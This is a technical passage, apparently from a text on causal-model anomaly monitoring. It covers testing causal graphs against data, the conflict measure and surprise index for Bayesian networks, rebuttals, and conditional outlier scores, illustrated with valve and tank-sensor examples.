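A causal discovery algorithm searches for the graph using data alone. Adee and colleagues decided against one because the number of possible graphs grows extremely fast with the number of variables (seven allow about 1.1 billion) and because data often can't distinguish the true graph from others. *Causal machine learning methods for understanding land use and land cover change* also describes the output as a set of statistically indistinguishable models, which outside knowledge, such as the order of events, may narrow down. The algorithms also need assumptions, for example that the data include every common cause. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) notes that such assumptions often fail in practice.

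Experts know which way water runs through a pipe, but they simplify their causal models and leave out causes they have never come across. According to *Evidence synthesis for constructing directed acyclic graphs (ESC-DAGs)*, a review of published causal graphs found that many were too simple and that researchers altered graphs to fit the data they had.

Several methods combine expert knowledge with data. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) describes one by Ankan and Textor, in which independence tests find pairs of variables where an arrow seems to be missing or unnecessary, and an expert decides what to change. It also cites a case study in which algorithms did about as well as expert knowledge. The study still advised novices against using the algorithms, because choosing one and judging its assumptions takes expertise. *From Guess2Graph* (2025) uses an expert's guesses only to choose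 the order in which an algorithm runs its tests. The expert cannot overrule a result, so a poor guess should mainly waste effort. For machinery with known pipes and wiring, an expert's graph seems the better starting point, and data can then be used to test it.

### The independences a graph implies

In a causal graph, each variable is independent of its non-descendants (the variables it does not influence, directly or indirectly) once we know the values of its parents. We can test the independences that this rule, the causal Markov condition, implies. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies none, so we cannot test it this way. The model with only a valve and a flow meter was such a graph.

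Suppose the plant adds a gauge for D, the pressure drop across a filter further down the pipe, and the engineers write

V → F → D, with D = 0.5F plus noise of standard deviation 5

The graph has no arrow from V to D, so it implies that V and D are independent given F. The valve opening and the pressure drop have a correlation of 0.87 across all readings, but the correlation should be zero among readings with the same flow.

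A simple test is to regress D on F and V and look at the coefficient of V. *Estimating the effect of familiarity in surgical teams on procedure time* tests its graph this way and reports a 95 per cent confidence interval for each coefficient. If the interval for V's coefficient excludes zero, that counts against the graph.

Now suppose there is a bypass pipe that the engineers do not know about. It opens along with the valve and carries extra water around the flow meter to the filter, so that in fact D = 0.5F + 0.5V plus the same noise. The coefficient of V is then 0.5 instead of 0, but the test needs enough readings to detect it:

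| Readings | Typical 95% interval for the coefficient of V | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.07 to 1.07 | Passes |
| 100 | 0.10 to 0.90 | Fails |
| 500 | 0.32 to 0.68 | Fails |

With a very large sample, however, the test will fail because of influences too weak to matter. *Too threatened to try*, a study of research on rays and skates, therefore counted a test as failed only if the p-value was below 0.05 after correction for the number of tests and the effect explained more than 5 per cent of the variance. All 35 independences in its graph passed. Both the correction and the minimum effect make it easier for the graph to pass, so a monitor may need stricter rules. The bypass accounts for about 5.6 per cent of the variation in pressure drop that remains once flow is known, so it would barely exceed a 5 per cent limit.

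A failed test suggests a place to revise the graph. *DMCD* (2026), a method that drafts a graph and then tests it, uses failures in this way. The researchers behind *Assessing the transportability of clinical prediction models for cognitive impairment* drew a graph from the medical literature, tested it on patient data, and added 13 arrows on the basis of the failures and their own expertise. The revised graph then needs fresh data, because the data that prompted the new arrows can no longer test them fairly. ("Using alarms to find missing causes" covers revision once the monitor is in use.)

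### How many failures are too many

A graph with dozens of variables may imply hundreds of independences, and tests will reject some of them even if the graph is right. In theory, a test at the 5 per cent level should wrongly reject 5 per cent of them. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) explains that this figure is unreliable because no general-purpose test of conditional independence keeps its error rate at the chosen level for every kind of data, and the error rate can rise with the number of variables held fixed. In some of the paper's simulations, a standard test rejected up to 20 per cent of the independences implied by the true graph, even after the usual corrections for multiple testing.

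They therefore compare the graph with shuffled versions of itself. A shuffled version keeps the pattern of arrows but reassigns the variable names at random, so V → F → D might become F → D → V. It implies the same number of independences, with the same numbers of variables held fixed, so its tests are about as prone to error as the original's. The p-value is the share of shuffled graphs that have no more violations than the original. A small p-value means the original fits the data better than nearly all the shuffled graphs.

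The valve chain is too short for this method. Its three variable names have six possible orders, and two of them, V → F → D and D → F → V, imply the same independence, so even with perfect data the p-value can't fall below 2/6, or 0.33. Eulig and colleagues compute this share of equivalent shufflings separately, as a measure of whether the test could refute the graph. The share is 0.08 for a chain of four variables and 0.017 for five, so a chain needs at least five variables for the test to refute it at the 5 per cent level.

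Eulig and colleagues call a testable graph falsified if its p-value exceeds the chosen level and "corroborated (but not verified)" if it does not. A graph is therefore treated as falsified unless the data provide enough evidence for it, so a correct graph can count as falsified merely because there are too few data. In their simulations, this happened only to some small graphs tested on ten observations.

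With 1,000 observations and 10 to 30 variables, the true graphs had average p-values below 0.005. Eulig and colleagues also simulated experts who knew the arrows among only some of the variables and guessed the rest. At the 1 per cent level, the test on average falsified graphs from experts who knew 60 per cent of the variables or fewer. They then tested three real systems, using graphs that were already accepted or, for the cloud application, derived from its design:

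| System | Variables | Arrows | Observations | Independences that failed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins in human immune cells | 11 | 19 | 853 | 8% | 0.03 |
| Fuel consumption of cars | 6 | 9 | 398 | 50% | below 0.05 |
| Response times in a cloud application | 39 | 40 | 432 | 22% | below 0.05 |

If we had expected 5 per cent of the independences to fail, we would have rejected all three graphs. Yet each did better than most of its shuffled versions, even the car graph, half of whose independences failed. A graph can therefore be better than random and still have many wrong arrows. Eulig and colleagues reply that the test is harder to pass than it looks. They ran three discovery algorithms on half of the protein data and tested the resulting graphs on the other half. Two of the three, NOTEARS and CAM, produced graphs that were not significantly better than random. The test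 is also practical for large systems, since 100 shufflings of a 200-variable graph took less than an hour.

### Graphs that pass the same tests

A wrong graph can pass every independence test. The graphs V → F → D, V ← F → D and V ← F ← D all imply that V and D are independent given F, and they imply no other independence. With suitable mechanisms, each reproduces the valve plant's past readings exactly. But they predict different average flows if an operator sets the valve to 60. In the original chain, V → F → D, the average flow rises to 120. In the other two graphs, the valve opening is an effect of the flow, so moving the valve leaves the average flow at 100. Arrow direction matters because, as case B showed, a reversed arrow makes the monitor flag the wrong part.

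A hidden common cause can also be mistaken for an arrow. Suppose the valve no longer affects the flow, but both follow a production schedule that the model leaves out. V and F are still correlated, and V and D are still independent given F, so the chain passes its test even though the arrow from V to F is false. A hidden cause of F and D is easier to detect. Among readings with the same flow, a low valve opening suggests that the hidden cause has raised the flow, and that cause also changes the pressure drop. V and D are therefore no longer independent given F, and the test fails with enough data.

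Eulig and colleagues prove that we can sometimes use an extra variable to distinguish an arrow from a hidden common cause. The extra variable must be statistically dependent on each variable in the model, but not an effect of any of them. A shift rota might qualify if different operators set the valve differently. Once we know V, the rota and F are independent if V influences F and the two have no hidden common cause, but remain dependent if there is one. The proof assumes faithfulness, meaning that no two influences happen to cancel out exactly.

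*A model for understanding the causes and consequences of walking impairments* describes the implied independences as necessary but not sufficient for a graph to be correct. *Causality and Semantic Separation* (2026) sets out when an observed dependence soundly refutes a graph. It cautions that experiments may miss some errors, because its theorem covers all mechanisms compatible with a graph, while experiments run only with the real ones. If several graphs survive testing, a monitor can keep them all, as described in "Recognising inputs the causal model does not cover".

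### Testing a graph with one extreme event

An unusual event can sometimes help distinguish between causal graphs when ordinary data cannot. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (Orchard, Faller and Janzing, 2026) uses the principle that weak outliers rarely cause strong ones. A graph is probably wrong if it implies that a mild deviation caused an extreme one.

The test gives each variable a conditional outlier score, −ln P, where P is the probability of a value at least as extreme given the values of the variable's parents. It leaves out the root cause, the variable where the event began, because that variable's mechanism has changed. If the graph is right, the remaining scores are independent, and each exceeds s with probability e^(−s). For two remaining variables whose scores add up to S, the p-value is e^(−S)(1 + S).

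Suppose an operator deliberately turns the valve to 85, and the gauges then show a flow of 173 and a pressure drop of 84. The valve setting V is the root cause, so the test uses the flow F and the pressure drop D.

| Graph | Score for F | Score for D | Sum | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V → F → D | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| V ← F → D | 7.8 | 0.5 | 8.3 | 0.002 |

In the original chain, the valve accounts for a flow of 170, and the remaining 3 is ordinary noise. In the other graph, the flow has no parents, so nothing explains why it is 3.5 standard deviations above its mean. We can therefore reject the other graph from this one reading, although no number of ordinary readings could have distinguished it from the chain.

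That result depends on knowing that the event began at the valve. If the root cause is unknown, Orchard and colleagues leave out each variable in turn and keep the largest p-value. Leaving out F then gives the wrong graph a p-value of about 0.8, because a disturbance that began in the flow would explain all three readings. But in their simulations with 20 variables, not knowing the root cause reduced the test's power only slightly.

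Orchard and colleagues also offer a cruder version that needs no fitted mechanisms. It scores each variable on its own and looks for variables with high scores whose causes have low scores. This requires the true graph to be a polytree, in which at most one path connects any two variables when we ignore the direction of the arrows.

They tried both versions on PetShop, a set of performance measurements from a cloud application made of many small services. A service that calls another has to wait for the answer, so engineers often reverse the map of calls and use it as a causal graph of delays. In the shuffling test, this graph did better than random in all three traffic conditions. The outlier tests still rejected it more often than their set false positive rate, and in heavy traffic they rejected it for almost every event. A graph can be better than random and still be wrong, which would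 explain both results. The cruder version may have rejected it for another reason, since services that share a database could easily break the polytree assumption.

Causal Chambers is a laboratory apparatus built to test causal methods, and researchers expect the graph of its light measurements to be accurate. The cruder tests rejected that graph no more often than the set false positive rate. The tests with fitted mechanisms rejected it slightly more often, and Orchard and colleagues suspect that errors in the estimated scores are the cause. The tests' guarantee on false positives holds if the probability of each value given its parents is known exactly, but the researchers had to estimate it from data with regressions.

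A monitor that scores readings against fitted mechanisms has the same weakness. Engineers also can't simply reuse its alarms as test events, because picking a reading for its extreme scores biases the test against the graph. Deliberate changes, such as turning the valve, avoid this bias, though each one tests mainly the variables downstream of it. Engineers can check how much the fitting errors matter by scoring ordinary readings that they held back from the fitting. If more than about 5 per cent of a variable's scores exceed 3, its fitted mechanism is too narrow and will cause false alarms even if every arrow in the graph is right.

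## Checking whether a whole set of observations fits together

A monitor with a tested causal model can compute how probable each new set of readings is, but a low probability is not enough reason to raise an alarm. Laskey (1991) explains in *Conflict and Surprise* that with many uncertain readings, every particular combination is improbable, including the ones that a healthy system produces every day. In *A Probabilistic Reasoning Environment* (1990), she gives the example of a weighted coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time. The most likely result of ten tosses is ten heads, yet its probability is only 0.35.

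The same thing happens with sensors that report whether a tank is full. Suppose the tank is full half the time and each sensor is right 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors. With two sensors, the probability that the first reports "full" and the second "not full" is 0.0475. With 46 sensors, the probability that they all report "full" is 0.047, and no other result is more probable. A probability threshold high enough to flag the two contradictory sensors would therefore also flag 46 sensors that all agree.

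The monitor therefore needs a reference point for judging the probability of the readings. In 1976, J. D. F. Habbema proposed adding up the probabilities of all combinations that are no more probable than the observed one, and flagging the readings if the total falls below a threshold between 1 and 10 per cent. This takes account of the number of readings, but the number of combinations to consider doubles with every two-state sensor, reaching about a billion with thirty sensors.

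### The conflict measure

Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues (1990), in *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict*, proposed a much cheaper comparison. Readings that share a cause should support one another, so their joint probability should be higher than it would be if they were independent. Their conflict measure is

c = log₂ [ P(x₁) × P(x₂) × … × P(x_k) / P(x₁, x₂, …, x_k) ]

where x₁ to x_k are the observed values. The numerator is the probability that the readings would have if they were independent but individually as common as the model says. A positive c means that independence explains the readings better than the model does.

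When two sensors disagree about the tank, the numerator is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the joint probability is 0.0475, so c is log₂ 5.26, or about 2.4. When they agree, c is −0.86.

The program gets the joint probability almost free of charge, because it updates its predictions after every reading anyway. It multiplies the probability of the first reading by that of the second given the first, and so on. Each reading adds to c the logarithm of its original probability divided by its updated one. With four sensors, two of which report "full" and two "not full", the sum runs as follows:

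| Reading | Original probability | Probability given earlier readings | c so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: full | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2: full | 0.5 | 0.905 | −0.86 |
| 3: not full | 0.5 | 0.052 | 2.40 |
| 4: not full | 0.5 | 0.095 | 4.79 |

The total does not depend on the order of the readings. HUGIN, the program that Jensen and colleagues used, uses a shortcut to compute the joint probability. It sets the entries in its probability tables that the readings rule out to zero, then adds up the rest.

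The model's ordinary output would not reveal this conflict. After four evenly split readings, the probability that the tank is full is 0.5, just as it was before any sensor reported. Jensen and colleagues make the same point with a burglar alarm that goes off while a seismometer in the house registers no vibration, although burglars and earthquakes would both shake it. The model calmly puts the probability of a burglary at 0.38, but c is 4.5. (Lecture slides on the same example, Kjærulff's *Analyses in Bayesian Networks* (2005), give 3.0, because they use natural logarithms. A threshold is meaningless without the base.)

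For continuous readings, probability densities replace probabilities. In the valve model, case A (valve at 85, flow 170) has a c of −10.4, and case B (valve at 50, flow 120) has a c of 8.8. The joint score flagged both cases, but the conflict measure flags only case B, where the relation between valve and flow is broken. In case A, a flow of 170 is rare, but a valve at 85 makes it much more likely, so the two readings support each other.

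The measure also splits into parts. For two groups of readings, a and b,

c(all) = c(within a) + c(within b) + c(between a and b)

Suppose the first two tank sensors share one cable and the other two share another. The sensors in each pair agree with each other, and each pair contributes −0.86. The conflict between the pairs is 6.5, so a technician would check the cables instead of any single sensor.

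Jensen and colleagues tried this on part of MUNIN, a large network for diagnosing nerve and muscle disorders. They asked the expert who had built it for a complete set of normal findings, entered them, and to their surprise got a c of 23.3. The partial scores pointed to one group of findings, and the expert realised he had given 200 microvolts for a value that should have been 540. With the correct value, c fell to −1.5. This is a single case, but nobody had planted the error. The groups depend on how the software arranges its calculations, so they need not match the parts of a machine or the arrows of the graph.

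### The surprise index and its bound

How large must c be before it means anything? Laskey answers this for a whole family of measures, of which c is one. She supposes that the model P applies except in some small share ε of cases, where some unknown distribution P° holds instead. By Bayes' rule, once the readings x are in, the odds that the model does not apply are

ε / (1 − ε) × P°(x) / P(x)

So low probability under P matters only if the alternative gives the readings a much higher one. But nobody has P°, because people build simplified models precisely to avoid describing every unlikely situation. Laskey's solution is a straw model, a simple rival that nobody needs to believe, chosen because it should fit better than P when P fails. For a straw model R, the surprise index is

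s(x) = log₂ [ R(x) / P(x) ]

The conflict measure is the surprise index for a straw model in which all the readings are independent.

If P is right, s reaches a value K or more with probability at most 2^(−K). The proof takes three steps. Let A be the set of all possible observations with s ≥ K. For every x in A, R(x) is at least 2^K times P(x), which means that P(x) ≤ 2^(−K) R(x). Adding this up over everything in A gives

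P(A) ≤ 2^(−K) R(A) ≤ 2^(−K)

because R(A) is a probability and can't exceed 1. The argument uses nothing about R except that it is a probability distribution, so it works for any straw model, however silly.

| Readings | Index | Bound | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sensors disagree | 2.40 | 0.19 | 0.095 |
| Four sensors split two against two | 4.79 | 0.036 | 0.0135 |

The bound is too high by a factor of 2 in the first row and about 2.7 in the second. This is because the proof replaces R(A) with 1, whereas independent sensors would disagree only half of the time, and four of them would split evenly in 37.5 per cent of cases. Multiplying the bounds by these figures gives the exact probabilities. For the MUNIN findings, c is 23.3 and the bound is about one in ten million.

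Statisticians have since built a general theory around this argument. They call a non-negative quantity an e-value if its average is at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true. According to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), if we reject a hypothesis when its e-value exceeds 1/α, the probability of rejecting a true hypothesis is at most α. The ratio R(x)/P(x) is an e-value, and *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) lists such likelihood ratios as common examples.

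Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *E-Values, Bayes Risk, Dual Role of Markov's Inequality*, warn that a likelihood ratio is an e-value only relative to the distribution under which its average has been certified. Here that distribution is P, so the bound is guaranteed only if the fitted model's numbers are correct. If the tank sensors are really right only 90 per cent of the time, four of them will split evenly in 4.9 per cent of cases, more than the 3.6 per cent the bound allows.

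The straw model must also be fixed before the readings arrive. Laskey points out that anyone can invent a model afterwards that predicted exactly what happened, and it will beat P by a huge margin. Trying several straw models and reporting the highest index is a milder form of the same mistake. With ten of them, all fixed in advance, the chance that at least one reaches K is at most 10 × 2^(−K), so the threshold must rise by log₂ 10, or about 3.3, to keep the same guarantee. ("Setting the alarm threshold and measuring whether the alarm works" covers the choice of K in use.)

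### What the conflict measure gets wrong

Jensen and colleagues treat any positive c as a sign of possible conflict, because coherent readings should make it negative. Laskey built a counterexample with two variables of three values each, whose nine combinations each have a probability of either 0.11 or 0.1125. The variables are nearly independent, and c is positive 55 per cent of the time even though the model is exactly right. But these positive values never exceed 0.03, so the example is an argument against using zero as the threshold.

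The tank sensors are a more ordinary example of why a threshold of zero is too low. If three of them read "full" and one reads "not full", c is 1.5. Working sensors produce such a three-to-one split 17 per cent of the time, because one of them is occasionally wrong. A threshold of zero would flag these splits and the even ones, which together make up more than 18 per cent of all sets of readings from a plant with nothing wrong.

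When the model is right, c can't be positive on average. Its average is minus the KL divergence from the model to the independent version, and that divergence is never negative. For the four sensors, the average is −1.9. The more strongly the readings depend on one another, the lower c normally is, which makes a conflict easier to detect when it affects most of the readings but harder to detect when it affects only a few.

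If four sensors on one tank agree and two sensors on another, unrelated tank contradict each other, c is −2.7 + 2.4 = −0.3, so the total does not reveal the contradiction. Nielsen and Jensen (2006), in *On-line Alert Systems for Production Plants*, met this problem when they applied the measure to industrial data. They first learned a network from 9,600 records of a coal-fired power plant in normal operation, then ran it on a period in which a pipe that carried coal into the plant became clogged, without knowing when the fault had occurred. In normal operation, c averaged about −20, and it became positive from observation 1136 onwards. The engineers then told them that the pipe had clogged between observations 1100 and 1144.

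The result is encouraging, but c had also fluctuated earlier, when the plant briefly reduced its load from 99 to 84 per cent with nothing broken. The method did less well in a second test, on simulated data from an oil production facility with 140 sensors, where c stayed negative throughout, even during large leaks. Large faults still made c jump from its usual level, but small ones were hard to see. Nielsen and Jensen therefore recommend watching for jumps as well as positive values.

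Their network was not a causal model. They learned it purely to get a joint probability and warn against reading its arrows as causes. The conflict measure makes no use of the arrows either. Reversing the arrow between valve and flow leaves the joint distribution unchanged, and with it every value of c. When Nielsen and Jensen looked for the source of the conflict by removing the readings that contributed most, the program picked out the sensor for the water content of the coal, since the model had no variable for the pipe. (Scores for single mechanisms do use the arrows, as "Finding which causal relation an input breaks" explains.)

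A more basic limit is that the index rises only if the straw model gives the readings a higher probability than P does, so it can't detect a failure to which the straw model gives an even lower probability. If a common fault makes all four tank sensors read "full" when the tank is empty, c is −2.7, the most reassuring value it can take. The valve's case C, an opening of 98 with a flow of 196, gets −17.7, a better fit than any other reading in the example, although no past reading above 88 supports the rule that makes it fit.

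### Choosing a better rival

Kim and Valtorta (1995), in *On the Detection of Conflicts in Diagnostic Bayesian Networks Using Abstraction*, tried to improve on assuming independence by using a straw model that a program can derive from the original. Their method sorts the variables of a diagnostic network into targets (the diseases), evidence (the findings) and others, such as age and gender. It removes the others, draws an arrow from every disease to every finding, and treats the diseases as independent. They call this removal of detail abstraction. The simplified model still represents that a disease causes several findings at once, but not that background factors make some pairs of diseases unlikely to occur together.

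Their example is an invented network for breast and liver cancer. In it, breast cancer mostly affects women, while liver cancer is linked to alcohol and so mostly to men. A lump that a doctor can feel points to breast cancer, diabetes points to liver cancer, and either cancer can cause a positive X-ray. The index for a patient with a lump and diabetes depends on whether there is also a positive X-ray:

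| Findings | Probability in the full model | If findings are independent | In the simplified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lump, diabetes | 0.0452 | 0.0622 (index 0.46) | 0.0619 (index 0.45) |
| Lump, diabetes, positive X-ray | 0.0388 | 0.0227 (index −0.77) | 0.0551 (index 0.51) |

Both straw models flag the unusual combination of a lump and diabetes. When the positive X-ray is added, the independence model no longer flags it, because the X-ray agrees with each of the other findings strongly enough to outweigh their disagreement with each other. In the simplified model, a positive X-ray is likely for a patient with either cancer, so the index stays positive.

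The idea is good, but the example is weak evidence for it. An index of 0.51 has a bound of 0.70, so Laskey's theorem would allow a sound model to produce values this high in up to 70 per cent of cases. Kim and Valtorta state the bound as an equation, which the sensor figures do not satisfy. They tested only small invented networks and call for more realistic trials. They also note that the simplified model may not always be the better rival, since the factors it drops may matter.

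Another approach needs no rival. In *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* (2013), Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues split one variable of the graph into two copies, estimate each copy from a separate group of evidence, and test whether the estimates differ. Suppose the estimate of a river's flow from the upstream gauges is 100, with a standard deviation of 3, and the estimate from the downstream gauges is 112, with a standard deviation of 4. The difference of 12 has a standard deviation of 5, so it is 2.4 standard deviations from zero, which gives a p-value of 0.016. Presanis and colleagues used the method to find contradictions among sources of data on HIV prevalence and the severity of influenza, and *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (2025) continues this work. The method is easier to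 interpret than c, but somebody has to decide where to split the graph.

### Rebuttals

Every mechanism depends on conditions that the model does not include. The rule that flow is twice the valve opening assumes that the pump is running and that nobody has disconnected the meter. In *A Probabilistic Reasoning Environment*, Laskey proposes storing exceptions to such conditions with the mechanism as rebuttals, which are statements that void the mechanism if true. The term comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's analysis of arguments. Only the most important exceptions are listed. The modeller considered some of the others and can recover them, and could find more by searching further, but some are not represented in the system at all.

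If the plant can observe a rebuttal directly, for instance through a maintenance switch on the meter, the monitor only has to check it. Otherwise it can estimate how probable the rebuttal has become. Laskey assumes for this purpose that a true rebuttal cuts the link between a variable X and its parents, so that X follows some fixed distribution R(X) whatever its parents do. The evidence then multiplies the odds of the rebuttal by

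the average of R(X) / P(X given its parents)

taken over the values that X and its parents may have, weighted by their probabilities given all the readings.

Suppose the rebuttal for each tank sensor is "this sensor is dead and reports at random", with a prior probability of 0.01. Three sensors report "full" and the fourth reports "not full". Together, the four readings make it 99.7 per cent certain that the tank is full. In a full tank, a working sensor reports "not full" with probability 0.05 and a dead one with probability 0.5, a ratio of 10. Allowing for the small chance that the tank is not full barely changes this ratio, so the probability that the fourth sensor is dead rises from 1 to 9 per cent. If two sensors report "full" and two "not full", the odds of being dead rise by a factor of 5.3 for all four, so there is no reason to suspect one more than another.

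The formula is exact if the model has only one rebuttal, and a good approximation if it has several but the others remain improbable. It generally takes about as much computation as adding the rebuttal to the network as a variable, so Laskey suggests watching only combinations of values for which R is much larger than P.

The builders of MUNIN had tried something similar by adding an "other" state to some variables, for causes they had not thought of. Jensen and colleagues point out that nobody can say what effects an unspecified cause should have, and that in practice the builders fed the network contradictory findings and adjusted the probabilities until "other" responded. They add that the extra states can make the network far larger. A rebuttal is easier to handle because it names a condition, which at least suggests what the variable will do when the condition holds.

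### A rare case or an uncovered one

High conflict may come from a situation that the model covers but to which it assigns a very low probability. Kim and Valtorta imagine a mineral classification system that receives a sample from the moon. The sample's readings will look improbable, and the user needs to know whether it is an unusual mineral of a kind the system covers or something the system was never built to handle.

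Jensen and colleagues give a first test. Adding a hypothesis H to the observations changes the conflict measure to

c(x, H) = c(x) − log₂ [ P(H given x) / P(H) ]

If the last term is larger than c(x), then H can explain the conflict away. The burglar alarm example adds floods to the model, with a probability of one in a thousand. The readings raise the probability of a flood by a factor of 2^5.6, and since 5.6 is larger than c(x), which is 4.5, a flood passes the test. But 2^5.6 is only about 49, so the probability of a flood is still only about 5 per cent. The test finds explanations that would account for the conflict if they were true. When Holmes, the owner of the house, sees heavy rain, the probability of a flood rises to 84 per cent.

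Laskey uses that last step as the test, which is to observe something else that is likely if the rare hypothesis is true and unlikely otherwise, and see whether the conflict goes down.

For example, the tank model might include power dips, which have a probability of 0.001 and during which sensors 3 and 4 always report "not full". If sensors 1 and 2 report "full" and the others report "not full", c is 4.5. A power dip passes the first test easily, with a score of 7.4, though its probability is only 17 per cent. The plant also has a voltage light, which comes on in 90 per cent of dips and 0.1 per cent of the rest of the time. If the light is on, c falls to −1.8 and the probability of a dip rises above 99 per cent, so this is a rare case that the model covers. If the light is off, c rises slightly to 4.8 and the probability of a dip falls to 2 per cent. The only good explanation left in the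 model is two independent sensor errors, so a cause that the model does not cover becomes a serious possibility.

The test works only if the model includes the rare hypothesis and the straw model does not predict the extra observation equally well. Laskey also recommends giving special attention to rare cases that the model covers, because its builders may have taken less care over parts they expected to need rarely.

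## Finding which causal relation an input breaks

The conflict measure can show that a set of readings does not fit together, but it does not use the arrows of the causal graph, so it cannot identify which relation the input breaks. A monitor can find that relation by scoring each variable separately, given the values of its parents.

### Outlier scores with and without the parents

The valve example earlier used squared noise terms, which suit linear rules with Gaussian noise. Janzing and colleagues define an outlier score that works for other variables too:

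S(x) = −ln P( τ(X) ≥ τ(x) )

The function τ measures how extreme a value is, for instance by its distance from the mean. The score is therefore minus the logarithm of the probability of a value at least as extreme. A score of 3 means about 5 per cent of values are at least as extreme, and a score of 7 means about one in 1,100 are. Scores correspond to the same probabilities for any continuous variable, so the score for a temperature can be compared with the score for a delay.

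Standard deviations are not comparable in this way. Suppose Y is exactly X³ and X is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If X is 4, it is 4 standard deviations from its mean, while Y is 64, which is 16.5 standard deviations from its own. Y looks much more unusual than X, although the causal relation between them holds. The outlier score is 9.7 for both, because Y is this extreme exactly when X is.

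The choice of τ determines which faults the monitor can find. An engineer who cares only about leaks might count only low flows as extreme, but case B, with its surplus flow, would then score almost 0. If a machine has two normal speeds, an abnormal speed halfway between them may lie at the mean, so τ should measure how low the probability density is rather than the distance from the mean.

The conditional outlier score, already used to test graphs against an extreme event, is this formula computed given the parents' values. The valve has no parents, so its conditional and unconditional scores are the same.

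| Case | V | F | Score of V | Score of F alone | Score of F given V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 170 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 120 | 0 | 1.1 | 9.7 |

The flow looks strange in case A and ordinary in case B when scored on its own. The conditional score gives the opposite result, which agrees with the squared noise terms.

Janzing and colleagues tried the idea on three English rivers that join, with one measuring station on each river and a fourth below the confluence. They fitted a linear rule to 3,267 days of readings, and used standard deviations as the score here because the noise looked roughly Gaussian. On 16 March 2019, the flow at the fourth station was 9.58 standard deviations from its mean but only 2.39 from the value predicted from the three upstream flows, because most of the high water had come from upstream. In simulations on 190 random graphs, conditional scores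 were consistently better than ordinary ones at identifying the variables that the researchers had disturbed.

### Recovering the noise term

To compute a conditional score, the monitor usually works out the noise term first. If the mechanism adds noise to a function of the parents, it subtracts the function's value from the observation:

noise = x − f(parents)

In case B this gives 120 − 2 × 50 = 20. If the size of the noise depends on the parents, the monitor also divides this difference by the standard deviation expected for those parents. Suppose the standard deviation of the flow noise is one tenth of the valve opening, so it is 5 at an opening of 50 and 8.5 at 85. A flow of 190 at an opening of 85 is again 20 too high, but that is only 2.4 standard deviations, so the score is 4.0 instead of 9.7.

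Some mechanisms do not allow this step. For example, a tank sensor that reports only "full" or "not full" gives the same report for many noise values. In that case, the monitor can take the probability from the table. If a working sensor reports "not full" for a full tank 5 per cent of the time, that report scores 3.0.

Janzing and colleagues treat a high score as evidence that the graph, the rule or the noise distribution no longer holds for this event. A badly fitted rule can therefore produce a high score as easily as a real fault, such as a broken pipe.

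### How one odd event spreads

Adding the pressure gauge from the earlier chain V → F → D gives a third variable, the pressure drop D, which is half the flow plus noise with a standard deviation of 5. In case A, the valve is at 85, the flow is 170 and the pressure drop is 85. Their own scores are 7.7, 7.3 and 6.1, so a monitor with a separate threshold on each gauge might raise three alarms. The conditional scores are 7.7, 0 and 0, because only the valve setting was unusual and the other two values followed from it.

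Janzing and colleagues quantify the principle, from the graph tests, that weak outliers rarely cause strong ones. If a cause scores at least c, its effect scores c + Δ or more with probability at most e^(−Δ). This follows because an effect scores c + Δ or more with probability at most e^(−(c + Δ)), and a cause scores c or more with probability e^(−c). Dividing the first probability by the second gives the bound. For example, among causes that score at least 5, no more than 5 per cent have an effect that scores 8 or more. The bound is an average over all causes that score at least c, and Ebtekar and colleagues point out that a strongly curved rule may turn a few quite ordinary inputs into extreme outputs every time.

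The graph test for an extreme event added up two independent conditional scores. For n of them, if the model is right and its variables are continuous, the probability of a sum of S or more is

e^(−S) × (1 + S + S²/2! + … + S^(n−1)/(n−1)!)

The terms in brackets are needed because the sum grows with the number of variables, averaging n when nothing is wrong. A single fault can also go unnoticed in the total. If one of a plant's 40 variables scores 9.7 and the other 39 average 1, the total is 48.7, and about 9 per cent of fault-free readings would score at least that high. It is therefore worth checking the individual scores too, with the correction for many simultaneous tests described in "Setting the alarm threshold and measuring whether the alarm works".

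### What can be proved about propagation

The formula for n scores holds because Janzing and colleagues define the joint score as a sum of conditional ones. Ebtekar and colleagues looked for a measure of strangeness that splits up this way without having been built to do so. They use randomness deficiency:

δ(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x)

K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs x, given a description of the distribution P. A typical sequence of 100 fair coin tosses has no description much shorter than 100 bits, so its deficiency is near 0. A hundred heads in a row is just as probable as any other sequence, but a short program can print it, so its deficiency is nearly 100. The measure also covers anomalies that are not extreme, such as several broken sensors that all send the same idle value.

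They prove that the deficiency of a whole set of observations equals the sum of each variable's deficiency given its parents. They also prove that if only one mechanism has behaved anomalously, no variable's own deficiency is larger than that mechanism's.

The proofs assume that the graph is correct and that the mechanisms are independent in a strong sense. This means that once we know a variable's parents and its mechanism, neither the other mechanisms nor any earlier values help to describe it more briefly. Both results hold only up to a constant that depends on the programming language, and no program can compute K(x) in general. We can therefore use the results only as a guide to choosing practical scores, such as the squared noise terms in the valve example.

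The independence matters because an input and a mechanism can each look normal on their own and still produce an extraordinary output together. For example, a mechanism might scramble a string of bits by flipping those at certain randomly chosen positions. If the input has ones at exactly those positions, the output is all zeros, even though the input looks random and the mechanism worked as designed. This would be a freak coincidence in nature, but an attacker who knew the mechanism could arrange it.

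The limit on propagation applies to the conditional anomaly at the source, not to the source variable's own score. In another of their examples,

X₂ = 2X₁ + noise and X₃ = X₁ − X₂ + noise

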